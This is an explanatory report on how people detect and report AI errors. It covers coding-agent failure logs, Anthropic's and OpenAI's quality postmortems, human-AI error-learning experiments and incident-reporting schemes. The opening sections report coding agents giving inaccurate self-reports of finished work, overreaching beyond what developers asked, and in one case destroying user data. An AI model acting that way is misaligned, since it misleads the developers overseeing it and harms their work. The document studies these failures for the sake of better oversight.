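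| Inaccurate self-report | 22.58% | An agent confirmed that a feature was complete, but it failed because a database column was missing |
| Faulty code | 17.82% | An agent wrote a test that expected the year 1961 where the program returned 1936 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 11.56% | An agent blamed outdated settings for errors that were in the project's own files |
| Overreach | 10.20% | A developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format |
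| Faulty command | 2.87% | An agent used a command format that the developer's Windows command line did not accept |

Clearer requests would probably not have prevented most of these errors. GPT-5.4 attributed 15% of the episodes to a vague or incomplete instruction, but 36% to an agent's failure to follow a clear one. In another 27%, the cause was not clear from the log. That share was about half for faulty code and inaccurate self-reports, because the cause often lay in files or test results that were not in the log.

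Inaccurate self-reports matter most for oversight, because a developer who reads that the work is finished and tested has less reason to check it. The logs contain only the false reports that developers discovered, usually because they tried the feature and it failed. The 22.58% is therefore a share of the errors that developers noticed, and agents may misreport their work much more often than the logs show.

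The mix of errors differed between the command line and editors. Violated constraints appeared in 49% of command-line episodes and 32% of editor episodes, while faulty code appeared in 8% of command-line episodes and 23% of editor episodes. Tang and colleagues link this to how people use the tools. In an editor, developers tend to work closely with the agent, while on the command line they hand over larger tasks. The two groups also used different agents for different kinds of work, so the setting may not be the cause.

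### What the errors cost

In about 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as breaking a program that had worked before. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent's change to a cloud login system destroyed existing user data, and the agent then prepared further changes that would have deleted the data again.

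Most of the episodes were near misses or minor nuisances partly because a developer was there to object, so these figures don't show that the agents were safe to leave alone. Tang and colleagues doubt that this protection will last as agents take on longer tasks with less supervision. The command-line sessions already give some reason for concern. When an agent did damage in those sessions, it affected something beyond the code, such as a live website or the project's shared history, in 41% of cases, compared with 16% in editors.

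Only 1,504 of the episodes (9.33%) had a visible resolution. The rest lack one mostly because people complain to a coding agent when something is broken, but move on to the next request without comment when it works.

Of the visible resolutions, 91.49% came after the developer pushed back. The developer took over the work in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. The study's definition of an episode accounts for much of the low self-correction rate. If an agent repaired a mistake before the developer said anything, there was no pushback and so usually no episode to count. The 91.49% figure is good evidence that developers do a lot of correcting, but it doesn't measure how much agents correct on their own.

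### Trouble that comes back

The chance that a session had an episode was 0.519 if the previous session in the project had one and 0.336 if it did not.

Trouble may recur because nobody fixed the cause of the first error, or because some projects are harder for agents or have developers who complain more. Suppose one session has no effect on the next, and half of all sessions come from projects where 62% of sessions have trouble and half from projects where 20% do. The chance of trouble would then be 52% after a troubled session and 34% after an untroubled one, almost exactly what Tang and colleagues found.

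Either way, the errors are partly systematic, because knowing a project's history helps predict them. The pattern was strongest for faulty commands. Among pairs of neighbouring sessions that both had trouble, the second was about four times as likely as usual to have a faulty command if the first had one. An agent that uses the wrong command format for a developer's computer will probably do so again, and one line in an instruction file might prevent it.

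Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell. Violated constraints and inaccurate self-reports grew as a share of episodes, while wrong diagnoses, overreach and faulty code shrank. A growing share doesn't necessarily mean more errors. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 5 per 100 messages while the share with violated constraints rose from 30% to 45%, violations would still fall from 3 to 2.25 per 100 messages.

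Developers also moved to command-line agents during this period, and sessions with those agents had fewer episodes per message (0.051, against 0.132 in editors). The change of tools may explain some of the overall fall. The share of violated constraints grew in both settings when they were analysed separately. The share of inaccurate self-reports also rose in both, but neither increase was statistically significant.

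Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards agents for code that passes tests, while it is harder to measure and reward whether they follow a developer's constraints and report their work honestly. This explanation fits the trend, but they didn't test it. Their data end in April 2026 and developers have newer models now, so the shares may be out of date.

### Errors that developers fix silently

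The study counted an error only if the developer mentioned it in the conversation. A developer can often correct a wrong variable name faster than she can describe it to the agent. When she fixes it herself, which is another case of first-order problem solving, the log contains no sign of the error.

Tang and colleagues think that the logs capture violated constraints and overreach fairly well, because people tend to complain about them, but that minor coding errors are among the most likely to go unrecorded. Suppose an agent violates 100 constraints and makes 100 small coding errors, and its developer complains about 80 of the violations but only 20 of the coding errors. The log will contain four times as many violations as coding errors. The ranking in the table therefore partly reflects which errors developers complain about, and an evaluator who chose tests in proportion to it would give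 too little weight to ordinary coding mistakes.

Researchers can recover some of the silent fixes by comparing the code an agent wrote with the code the developer kept, much as the vendor of an AI scribe can compare a draft with the signed note. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) did this with the Entire logs. An early version of those logs had supplied part of Tang and colleagues' data. By September 2026 the *SWE-chat* collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects.

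Developers committed only 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote and deleted about 30% before committing. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 of these deletions by hand to see whether the code had moved elsewhere, and in 92 cases it had not reappeared in any form.

When a developer deletes an agent's code, the deletion shows an evaluator where to look for possible errors, even if the developer never complained to the agent. But it comes without a reason and does not prove that the code was wrong, because the developer may have tried an idea and dropped it.

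Code that developers keep can also be wrong. When agents wrote nearly all of the code, developers kept more of it (65.0%), perhaps because it was better or because they examined it less closely. A security scanner found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines in these commits, compared with 0.12 in commits written entirely by people. If nobody reads an insecure line, nobody objects to it, edits it or deletes it, so there is no sign of the problem in the conversation or the code history.

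The worst sessions may be missing from the collection. Entire saves a log when the developer commits code, so if a developer gives up and throws everything away, the session's log is never saved. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes agents look more successful than they are.

In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, developers interrupted the agent or pushed back in 50.2% of their prompts, while the agent stopped to ask them a question in only about 3% of turns. Tang and colleagues found roughly one episode of pushback for every 20 developer messages in command-line sessions, about a tenth as many. The two studies counted different things, and neither result is an error rate. Baumann and colleagues included corrections in which the developer only supplied missing information, and a single episode in Tang and colleagues' study could contain several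 objections.

The first version of *SWE-chat*, from April 2026, reported that 44% of code survived and that 44% of turns contained pushback. Both shares have since risen, which may mean that agents have become more useful and also more annoying. Either increase could also be due to a change in developers and tools, since the number of projects more than tripled between the versions and the share of sessions that used Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%.

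### How complaints reached Anthropic in 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. By late August they had become frequent and persistent enough for the company to start an investigation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes what it found:

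1. From August 5, some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it much worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16%.
2. From August 25, a configuration error on some servers occasionally made the models choose very unlikely words. A person who asked a question in English might get a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with obvious syntax errors.
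3. In the same week, a change to the way the models select each word exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code for its chips. As a result, a model sometimes ignored the most probable next word.

Users' reports seemed to contradict each other. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong servers, after which their later messages were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had problems for hours while others noticed nothing. Three faults overlapped on different hardware, so the reports looked like random variation, although each fault had a definite cause.

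Anthropic's own workaround had hidden the third fault. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable word even when they had set the model to always choose it, so they added a patch to compensate. In August 2025 they rewrote that part of the code and removed the patch, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. But the patch had also hidden a second, deeper bug that nobody knew about.

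Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If an evaluation checks only whether the final answer is right, a model that makes more errors and then fixes them can score nearly as well as before.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation because they limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. When a developer fixes an error without reporting it, Anthropic doesn't hear about it, and its engineers may be unable to see the conversation where it happened.

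User reports helped find the faults. For example, Anthropic first noticed the compiler fault in one model, then realised that complaints about another, Opus 3, fitted the same pattern. The company has since added tests for unexpected foreign characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems customers use, and to build tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy.

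### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Much the same thing happened again about six months later. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a new wave of complaints to three changes:

1. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to reduce delays. Users said the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
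2. On March 26 it released an update that was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, this happened on every later turn as well, and Claude lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
3. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep messages short. This made the code worse, and the company removed it four days later.

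Anthropic had started investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. Many employees were using a different version from the public one. Even when engineers tested the public version, an unrelated change to the display suppressed the second fault in most sessions. The instruction about short messages had passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found that it caused a 3% drop on one evaluation only after running a broader set of tests.

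The improvements promised in 2025 evidently did not prevent this. They mainly targeted faults in Anthropic's servers, but the new faults were in the Claude Code product. An evaluation built in response to one set of complaints may do little to catch the problems behind the next set.

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the individual actions an agent takes. According to LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Laurenzo found that Claude used to read files and gather context before acting but had shifted to editing first. Engineers can measure a specific change like this, which makes it far more useful to them than a complaint that the tool has got worse. The logs were not enough to establish which of Anthropic's changes, if any, was responsible.

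LeadDev reports that other users had assumed the problem was their own fault. People who blame themselves are unlikely to file a report. Fortune (2026) describes users who felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses. Some canceled their subscriptions. The company could have learned from the cancellations that these users were unhappy, but not what had gone wrong.

Anthropic said it could find and fix the problems because of its users, especially those who used the feedback command or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. It said it would have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, run a broad set of evaluations whenever it changes the tool's built-in instructions, and release risky changes gradually.

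### OpenAI's two investigations

OpenAI had a similar experience with its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that public complaints increased after the company released a new model in September 2025, although the Codex team saw no immediate evidence of a problem in its own use or its main product statistics. The team moved all OpenAI employees onto the same setup as customers and began sorting through more than 100 reports a day. It also improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it.

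The investigation found several small faults rather than a single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. When a conversation got too long, Codex summarised it and continued from the summary, and its performance dropped with each summary. Another bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. A fault that rare would barely change an average over all sessions, but a user who got half an answer in Korean would easily notice it.

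In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user called johnzfitch describes a fault that the team missed. It had been in Codex since October 1, 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. In January 2026 johnzfitch reported it with the cause, measurements and a way to reproduce it, and a fix followed the next day. This is the user's own account, but the report resembles how Hager helped AECL reproduce Malfunction 54.

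Most of these complaints were about tools that had recently got worse. Users noticed the change because they remembered how well the tool had worked a few weeks earlier. They have no such comparison for an error that a coding agent has always made. They may just get used to correcting it, or add a rule to an instruction file, without telling the maker. Complaints therefore probably reveal new faults better than old ones.

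A vague complaint can start a useful investigation. In November 2025, users complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking the model's verbal habits. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in the model's answers asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch.

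The cause became clear only after a later model, GPT-5.4, mentioned the creatures even more. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of its responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI found that the training for this personality had tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures, and that the habit had spread to answers given without the personality. The company removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. OpenAI's engineers added an instruction to Codex to suppress such mentions, much as a developer would add a line to an instruction file.

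## Experiments on learning and teaching when an AI errs

Professionals learn on the job which errors their tools make, and it is often hard to check whether they have learned the right ones. In an experiment, researchers can choose the errors and compare what participants do with what they should have done. Much of this research builds on a game about a factory with a fictional AI called Marvin.

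### Learning Marvin's mistakes

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had online workers decide whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective. The objects differed in features such as shape, color and size. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object, and the worker could accept it or press a "compute" button that always gave the right answer.

Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid off only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers decided at random which objects were defective, so workers couldn't get better at inspecting them and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

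In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on small red ones, but then lost more on small blue ones. She learned to override Marvin on those too, made another mistake on a red one, and then realized that color didn't matter. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds.

Workers earned more when the AI erred on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it erred on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible patterns to consider.

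How consistently Marvin's errors followed the pattern also mattered. When Marvin erred on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the pattern but was right about all the others, workers still improved, and eventually all of them chose correctly. When Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't, the share of workers who chose correctly stayed close to half.

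The payoffs may explain some of this failure. In the last version, accepting Marvin's answer on an object outside the pattern earned only 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when Marvin was always right about such objects. Workers had little to gain by learning the pattern, and the occasional 16-cent loss outside it could easily mislead them. But professional tools probably resemble this version most, since software that often misreads brain scans with metal in them will misread some scans without metal too.

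The experiment probably makes learning look easier than it is. Each version had 25 workers, and Bansal and colleagues discarded the results of the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude workers who weren't trying. Some of the excluded workers may have tried and failed to learn the pattern.

*Beyond Accuracy* appeared in 2019, but *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a study in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, notes that little research has yet compared different patterns of AI errors. In *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) used a simulated drone task to compare misses and false alarms. Earlier research had found that the two affect users differently, but had not established whether this is because one is easier to notice or because it changes how much people trust the tool.

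### When an update changes the errors

A user who has learned a tool's error boundary can be caught out when the maker updates the tool. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, define the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

C(h₁, h₂) = (Σ A(x, h₁(x)) × A(x, h₂(x))) ÷ (Σ A(x, h₁(x)))

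Here h₁ is the old model and h₂ is the new one. A is 1 if a model's recommendation for case x is right and 0 if wrong. The numerator is the number of cases that both models get right, and the denominator is the number that the old model gets right.

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases. Its user knows which 20 it gets wrong, overrides it on those and gets 18 of them right, so together they score 98. The new model is right on 88 cases, but on only 70 of the original 80. The compatibility of the update is 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%. If the user keeps the old habits, the results are:

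| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Right among the 80 cases where the user accepts the AI's answer | 80 | 70 |
| Right among the 20 cases where the user overrides it | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 98 | 88 |

The AI now gets eight more cases right, but the team gets ten fewer. A newcomer who accepts every answer would go from 80 to 88, so the update helps the least experienced user and harms the most experienced one. If the experienced user learned the new model's 12 errors and overrode those instead, with the same 90% success rate, the team would score about 99, only one more than before the update.

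Bansal and colleagues tested this with the Marvin game. Workers played 150 rounds, and halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group the update was compatible, so if Marvin had erred on all blue squares, for example, it now erred only on small ones. For another group it was incompatible, and Marvin began to err on objects it had previously got right. Workers with the compatible update did better than those whose Marvin stayed at 80%, but workers with the incompatible update did worse, despite Marvin's higher accuracy. Their performance stabilised after a few dozen quick rounds, as they learned the new pattern, but a professional who sees few errors might need months to learn one.

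Real models can be much less compatible than the one in the worked example. The researchers trained models on 200 examples each to predict whether a convict would reoffend, a hospital patient would die or a borrower would fail to repay a loan. They then trained a replacement for each model on 5,000 examples. All the replacements did better on a standard measure of performance, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. Few products change so drastically in one update, so these figures may be unusually low.

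Developers usually train such a model by minimising its loss, a number that is larger when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. Bansal and colleagues propose adding a penalty for new errors, which they call dissonance:

L_c = L + λ × D

L is the ordinary loss, D is the same loss counted only on cases that the old model got right, and λ sets the weight of D. If λ is 1, an error on one of those cases counts twice as much as an equally confident error elsewhere. In tests on the same three kinds of data, developers could make updates more compatible up to a point with little drop in accuracy, but further compatibility lowered accuracy noticeably. Training the new model to imitate the old one worked less well, partly because the new model could copy the old one's mistakes.

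Updates to language models can also cause new errors. *MUSCLE* (2024) found new-error rates above 60% for some combinations of update and task, although on tasks such as summarising a conversation, even a small drop in score could count as an error. The rates were higher when the new model was only slightly better overall. A training method similar in purpose to Bansal and colleagues' penalty reduced these rates.

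Users may not know that an AI system has changed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls this problem "update opacity" and argues that it is worst for users who already know a system well and feel confident about it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it less accurate. The outdated rules in coding agents' instruction files are a written form of the same problem.

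A compatible update protects a user's trust in the tool but can still break a workaround. The formula ignores cases that the old model got wrong, so an update that only fixes errors gets a perfect score. Such an update is harmless if the user's workaround is to override the tool and judge independently. But the engineers who entered false temperature coefficients for hot pipes would start getting wrong answers once the software handled hot pipes correctly. A maker that doesn't know about such a workaround can't warn users to stop using it.

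### Telling users where the AI is weak

Workers in the Marvin game had to discover the AI's errors by losing money. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested whether a written warning would help. They recruited 225 online workers for three tasks. On each task, 25 people worked without AI, 25 had an AI's answers, and 25 had the answers plus descriptions of where the AI was weak. Each description appeared only beside the type of case it covered, and might give the AI's accuracy on that type as 20%.

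The researchers showed each participant 30 cases and chose the AI's answers themselves. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five cases in one group where it was weak, and one of five in another. Overall, it was right 73% of the time, although the researchers told participants it was 90% accurate.

| Task | Where the AI was weak | Overall accuracy with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words, and reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Better than without AI, but not significantly better than with AI alone |
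| Labeling satellite images | Clouds and glaciers, and meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Identifying birds | Two species of wren, and two species of woodpecker | Better than without AI, but not significantly better than with AI alone |

Cabrera and colleagues conclude that descriptions can significantly improve accuracy, but this holds only when compared with people who had no AI. A hospital that already uses an AI tool would want to know whether adding descriptions helps, and adding them had no significant overall effect in any of the three tasks. But each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

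The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw the AI's answers without descriptions did worse on these birds than people who had no AI, but people who saw both did not. The descriptions apparently kept the AI from misleading people who could tell the birds apart on their own.

In the fake-review task, the AI was right about only one in five of the reviews with many exclamation marks. Because every review was either genuine or fake, reversing the AI's answer every time would have got four out of five right. But participants with descriptions did no better on these reviews than those without. Cabrera and colleagues think these participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A more useful description would have told them to reverse its answer.

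The satellite images left little room for improvement, because people got about 90% right without help and could spot the AI's errors for themselves.

Participants with descriptions also relied more on the AI for ordinary cases without warnings, which helped them because the AI was nearly always right on these. But a real tool's list of known weaknesses will be incomplete, and users may assume that an answer without a warning is safe. Users who have read a description of a tool's false alarms could then be less likely to catch its misses.

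Descriptions had no significant effect on how much participants trusted the AI, how helpful they found it, or whether they wanted to use it again. A survey of trust alone would not have shown the changes in how people used it.

### Teaching people when to defer

A more ambitious approach is to train users before they start. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, did this with 150 online workers, 50 in each of three groups. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages or pressed a button to let an AI answer. The simulated AI was always right on some topics, such as musicians or soccer, and always wrong on others.

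The main group practised on nine questions. After each one, participants saw the right answer, the AI's answer and two similar examples that helped show where the AI's strength or weakness ended. They then wrote a rule in their own words. In the test, they answered 15 questions without feedback and could look at their rules.

Only 25 of the 50 participants worked out the right lessons. Others wrote rules that were irrelevant or too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people. In a second group, which learned from examples with important words highlighted, 14 of 50 worked out the right lessons.

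The main group scored 58.2 for how closely their answers matched the correct ones, and an untaught group scored 57.6, so there was no overall gain. The comparison was slightly unfair, because the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. People who had written correct rules often didn't follow them. They still scored nine points higher than people who hadn't written correct rules, but they may simply have been more careful readers.

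Two years later, in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) had software write the rules instead. The software compared the cases people handled better with those the AI handled better, and a language model described each group of similar cases in words. The researchers then used examples to teach participants these rules.

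In the first task, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. Each condition had 50 people, who judged 20 images apiece. People with the AI's help got 77.2% right, slightly less than either people or the AI alone. People who had also learned the rules got 82.6% right, a statistically significant improvement and better than the AI's 79.0%. This is the strongest evidence here that people can be taught a real model's error boundary and use it. Rules from an older method of finding an AI's weak spots produced a smaller gain that could have been due to chance.

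In the second task, participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model that is now very old. Those who learned the rules got 74.4% right, and those who didn't got 75.0%. A third group had no lessons, but each question came with a recommendation on whether to use the AI. This group took longer and got 69.8% right, although the drop in accuracy was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

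Mozannar and colleagues suggest that teaching made no difference to the second task because GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty, which already helped people decide when to distrust it. The AI was also much more accurate than the participants, who got only 52.8% of the questions right by themselves. Even a user who knows exactly which of the AI's answers are wrong may then be unable to correct them.

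### Generated diagrams and translations

Marvin could be wrong in only one way about each object, but a generative AI can make many different mistakes in a single answer. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) doubt that findings about simpler tools necessarily apply to generative ones. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written requests. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

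Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to lower bids more than failures on hard ones, but the difference was only about a cent and could have been due to chance.

People seem to have reacted weakly even to the number of failures. A chance at 50 cents is worth 45 cents if the tool succeeds 90% of the time and 25 cents if it succeeds half the time. The value fell by 20 cents, but the bids fell by only six. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own requests and may have doubted that they could. The experiment also measured how much people wanted to use the tool, not whether they could predict which diagrams it would get wrong.

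In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with real speech translation errors. Forty-five online participants heard passages in French and read an AI system's English translation. For each sentence, they could accept the translation or give up part of their possible reward to get a professional one. A separate AI then used the finished passage to answer a question. Participants earned points if it answered correctly and lost points if they had left in an error that led it to the wrong answer.

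Over 16 passages, participants with intermediate or fluent French got better at choosing which sentences to replace. Those with basic French did not, and tended to request more professional translations to be safe. The intermediate group improved fastest, perhaps because fluent participants did well from the start.

Participants mostly noticed surface errors, such as an incomplete sentence. They had much more trouble noticing that the system was weak on particular topics, such as sport. A transcript of the French helped them learn where the system went wrong. Highlighting likely errors improved their accuracy, but they came to depend on the highlights and learned less about the system. Each combination of language level and display had only four to seven people, so these comparisons need repeating with more participants.

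If the result holds up, users need some knowledge of the subject to learn what errors a tool makes. A person who knows no French can't tell whether a fluent English translation of a French sentence has the wrong meaning. Beginners who use AI for tasks they can't do themselves may therefore remain poor judges of it, however long they use it.

### From online games to expert work

A game like Marvin's leaves out the expert's own ability. Workers knew nothing about the objects beyond what they could see, and the compute button was always right. A radiologist who overrides a tool has to rely on her own reading of the scan, which may also be wrong. The participants who read fake reviews found that knowing an AI was probably wrong didn't tell them the right answer.

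Expertise can also protect people who have not learned an error pattern. The child welfare screeners in Allegheny County compensated for many miscalculated scores even though nobody had told them about the fault. Cabrera and colleagues acknowledge that doctors or lawyers might notice more of an AI's failures than their participants did, or pay less attention to descriptions of those failures.

But expertise does not reliably protect people either. For example, each error that researchers planted in AI-drafted replies to patients got past most of the physicians who checked the replies. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) cites large gains from AI help in some studies and none in others, including one with expert radiologists. Based on its mathematical model, one reason may be that a person and an AI often rely on some of the same evidence, and a person who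 treats the AI's opinion as independent confirmation counts that evidence twice. In the paper's simulations, getting people to trust the AI the right amount recovered about 2.6 percentage points of accuracy with a strong AI and almost nothing with a weak one.

Workers in the experiments also get much better feedback than professionals do. At 80% accuracy, Marvin makes about 30 errors in 150 rounds, and workers learn immediately whether they were right to accept each answer. At the rate physicians reported at Davis, an AI scribe would make a serious error in about eight of 150 drafts, and a physician would learn only from those she noticed. The laboratory results therefore probably overstate how quickly professionals learn a tool's misses, though they may be a fair guide to how quickly professionals learn its obvious false alarms.

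Professionals also face different incentives from workers in the Marvin game, who lost nothing by overriding the AI unnecessarily. Professionals can feel pressure to agree with an AI, as some of Allegheny County's screeners did, and training that teaches only where the AI errs won't remove that pressure.

Someone has to find an AI's error boundary before anyone can teach it. Bansal and colleagues invented Marvin's errors, and Cabrera and colleagues chose where their AI would fail. The software that wrote rules about traffic lights needed the correct answer for each image and records of how people had judged the images with and without the AI. Few workplaces have such data. Cabrera and colleagues suggest asking users to report recurring failures and combining the reports into descriptions for everyone else.

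## Incident reporting and evaluation built on users' error reports

American aviation has combined its users' reports in this way for fifty years. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic clearance on the way into Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

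The FAA started a reporting program in 1975, but after six months it had received no reports, according to the pilots' association AOPA. The airline pilots' union told the agency that pilots would not report to the FAA, which can fine them and suspend their licenses. The FAA therefore agreed to pay for a program run by NASA, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

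### How a pilot's report becomes an alert

Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else involved can report an event or a hazard. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

1. Two analysts read each report within five working days. The analysts are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
2. If the report describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to an organization that is able to fix it.
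3. They combine reports of the same event and may phone the reporter to clear up details.
4. They return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing. They remove all other identifying details and destroy the original.
5. They add selected reports to a public database. FAA's *Business Rules* puts the share at less than 20%.

Reporters get limited protection in return. If a pilot reports a violation within ten days, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspension, as long as the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The agency can still formally find that the pilot broke the rule.

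NASA has no power to order repairs, so an alert works only if the recipient acts on it. In 2023, it sent an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the markings met the standards, but agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. By spring 2026, NASA's reporting scheme had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

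The scheme is mainly for reporting errors that somebody caught in time, such as when a pilot recovers from the 777's autothrottle trap. NASA forwards accident reports to the NTSB instead of processing them.

ASRS reports are good evidence that a hazard exists but poor evidence of how common it is. The FAA warns against using them to determine trends, because many events go unreported and nobody verifies most reports. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, but the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet in 2020. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 reports in February 2026 and mechanics filed 260, but this doesn't mean that mechanics see fewer hazards.

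Until 1995, the database also left out the make and model of the aircraft, so anyone searching for a fault in one type of airliner would have found little useful information in those records. A scheme for reporting AI errors would have the same problem if it removed the tool's name and version to protect reporters.

### Whether existing channels accept a caught error

In the United States, makers of medical devices must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to one if it happened again. So, for example, if software labels a scan showing a brain bleed as normal and the radiologist catches the error, the maker may have to report it even though the patient was unharmed.

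But the maker has to hear about it first, and hospitals are only required to report deaths and serious injuries, not malfunctions. It may also be unclear whether a miss is a malfunction. If the maker documents that the software misses one bleed in ten, a missed bleed could count as normal performance. Some tools may not be covered at all. Dai and colleagues, who studied AI scribes, note that it is unclear whether scribes are subject to regulation as medical devices.

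Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than Algorithms*, analysed 266 FDA reports about devices that use machine learning. About 16% described actual harm and 66% a hazard that could have led to harm. Only 4% described a near miss in which somebody stepped in to prevent harm. Most events involved problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images, rather than with the algorithm's output. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports*, read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged about a quarter to be potentially related to the AI, but about a third contained too little information to tell.

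The EU's AI Act sets a higher threshold. Its *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to report any "serious incident" to national authorities. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider normally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, 10 if somebody died, and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a widespread infringement. According to the law firm Freshfields, an organization using the system must report the incident itself if it can't reach the provider within 24 hours.

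An error that a user caught before it did any of this harm does not qualify. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks among the reporting duty's aims, but if reports are required only after harm, a defect whose errors users reliably correct will be detected late.

The reporting duty has also been delayed in practice, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It doesn't list Article 73, which contains the reporting duty, among the postponed provisions, but the duty has little to apply to until those rules take effect. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the starting dates as December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as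 hiring and policing, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

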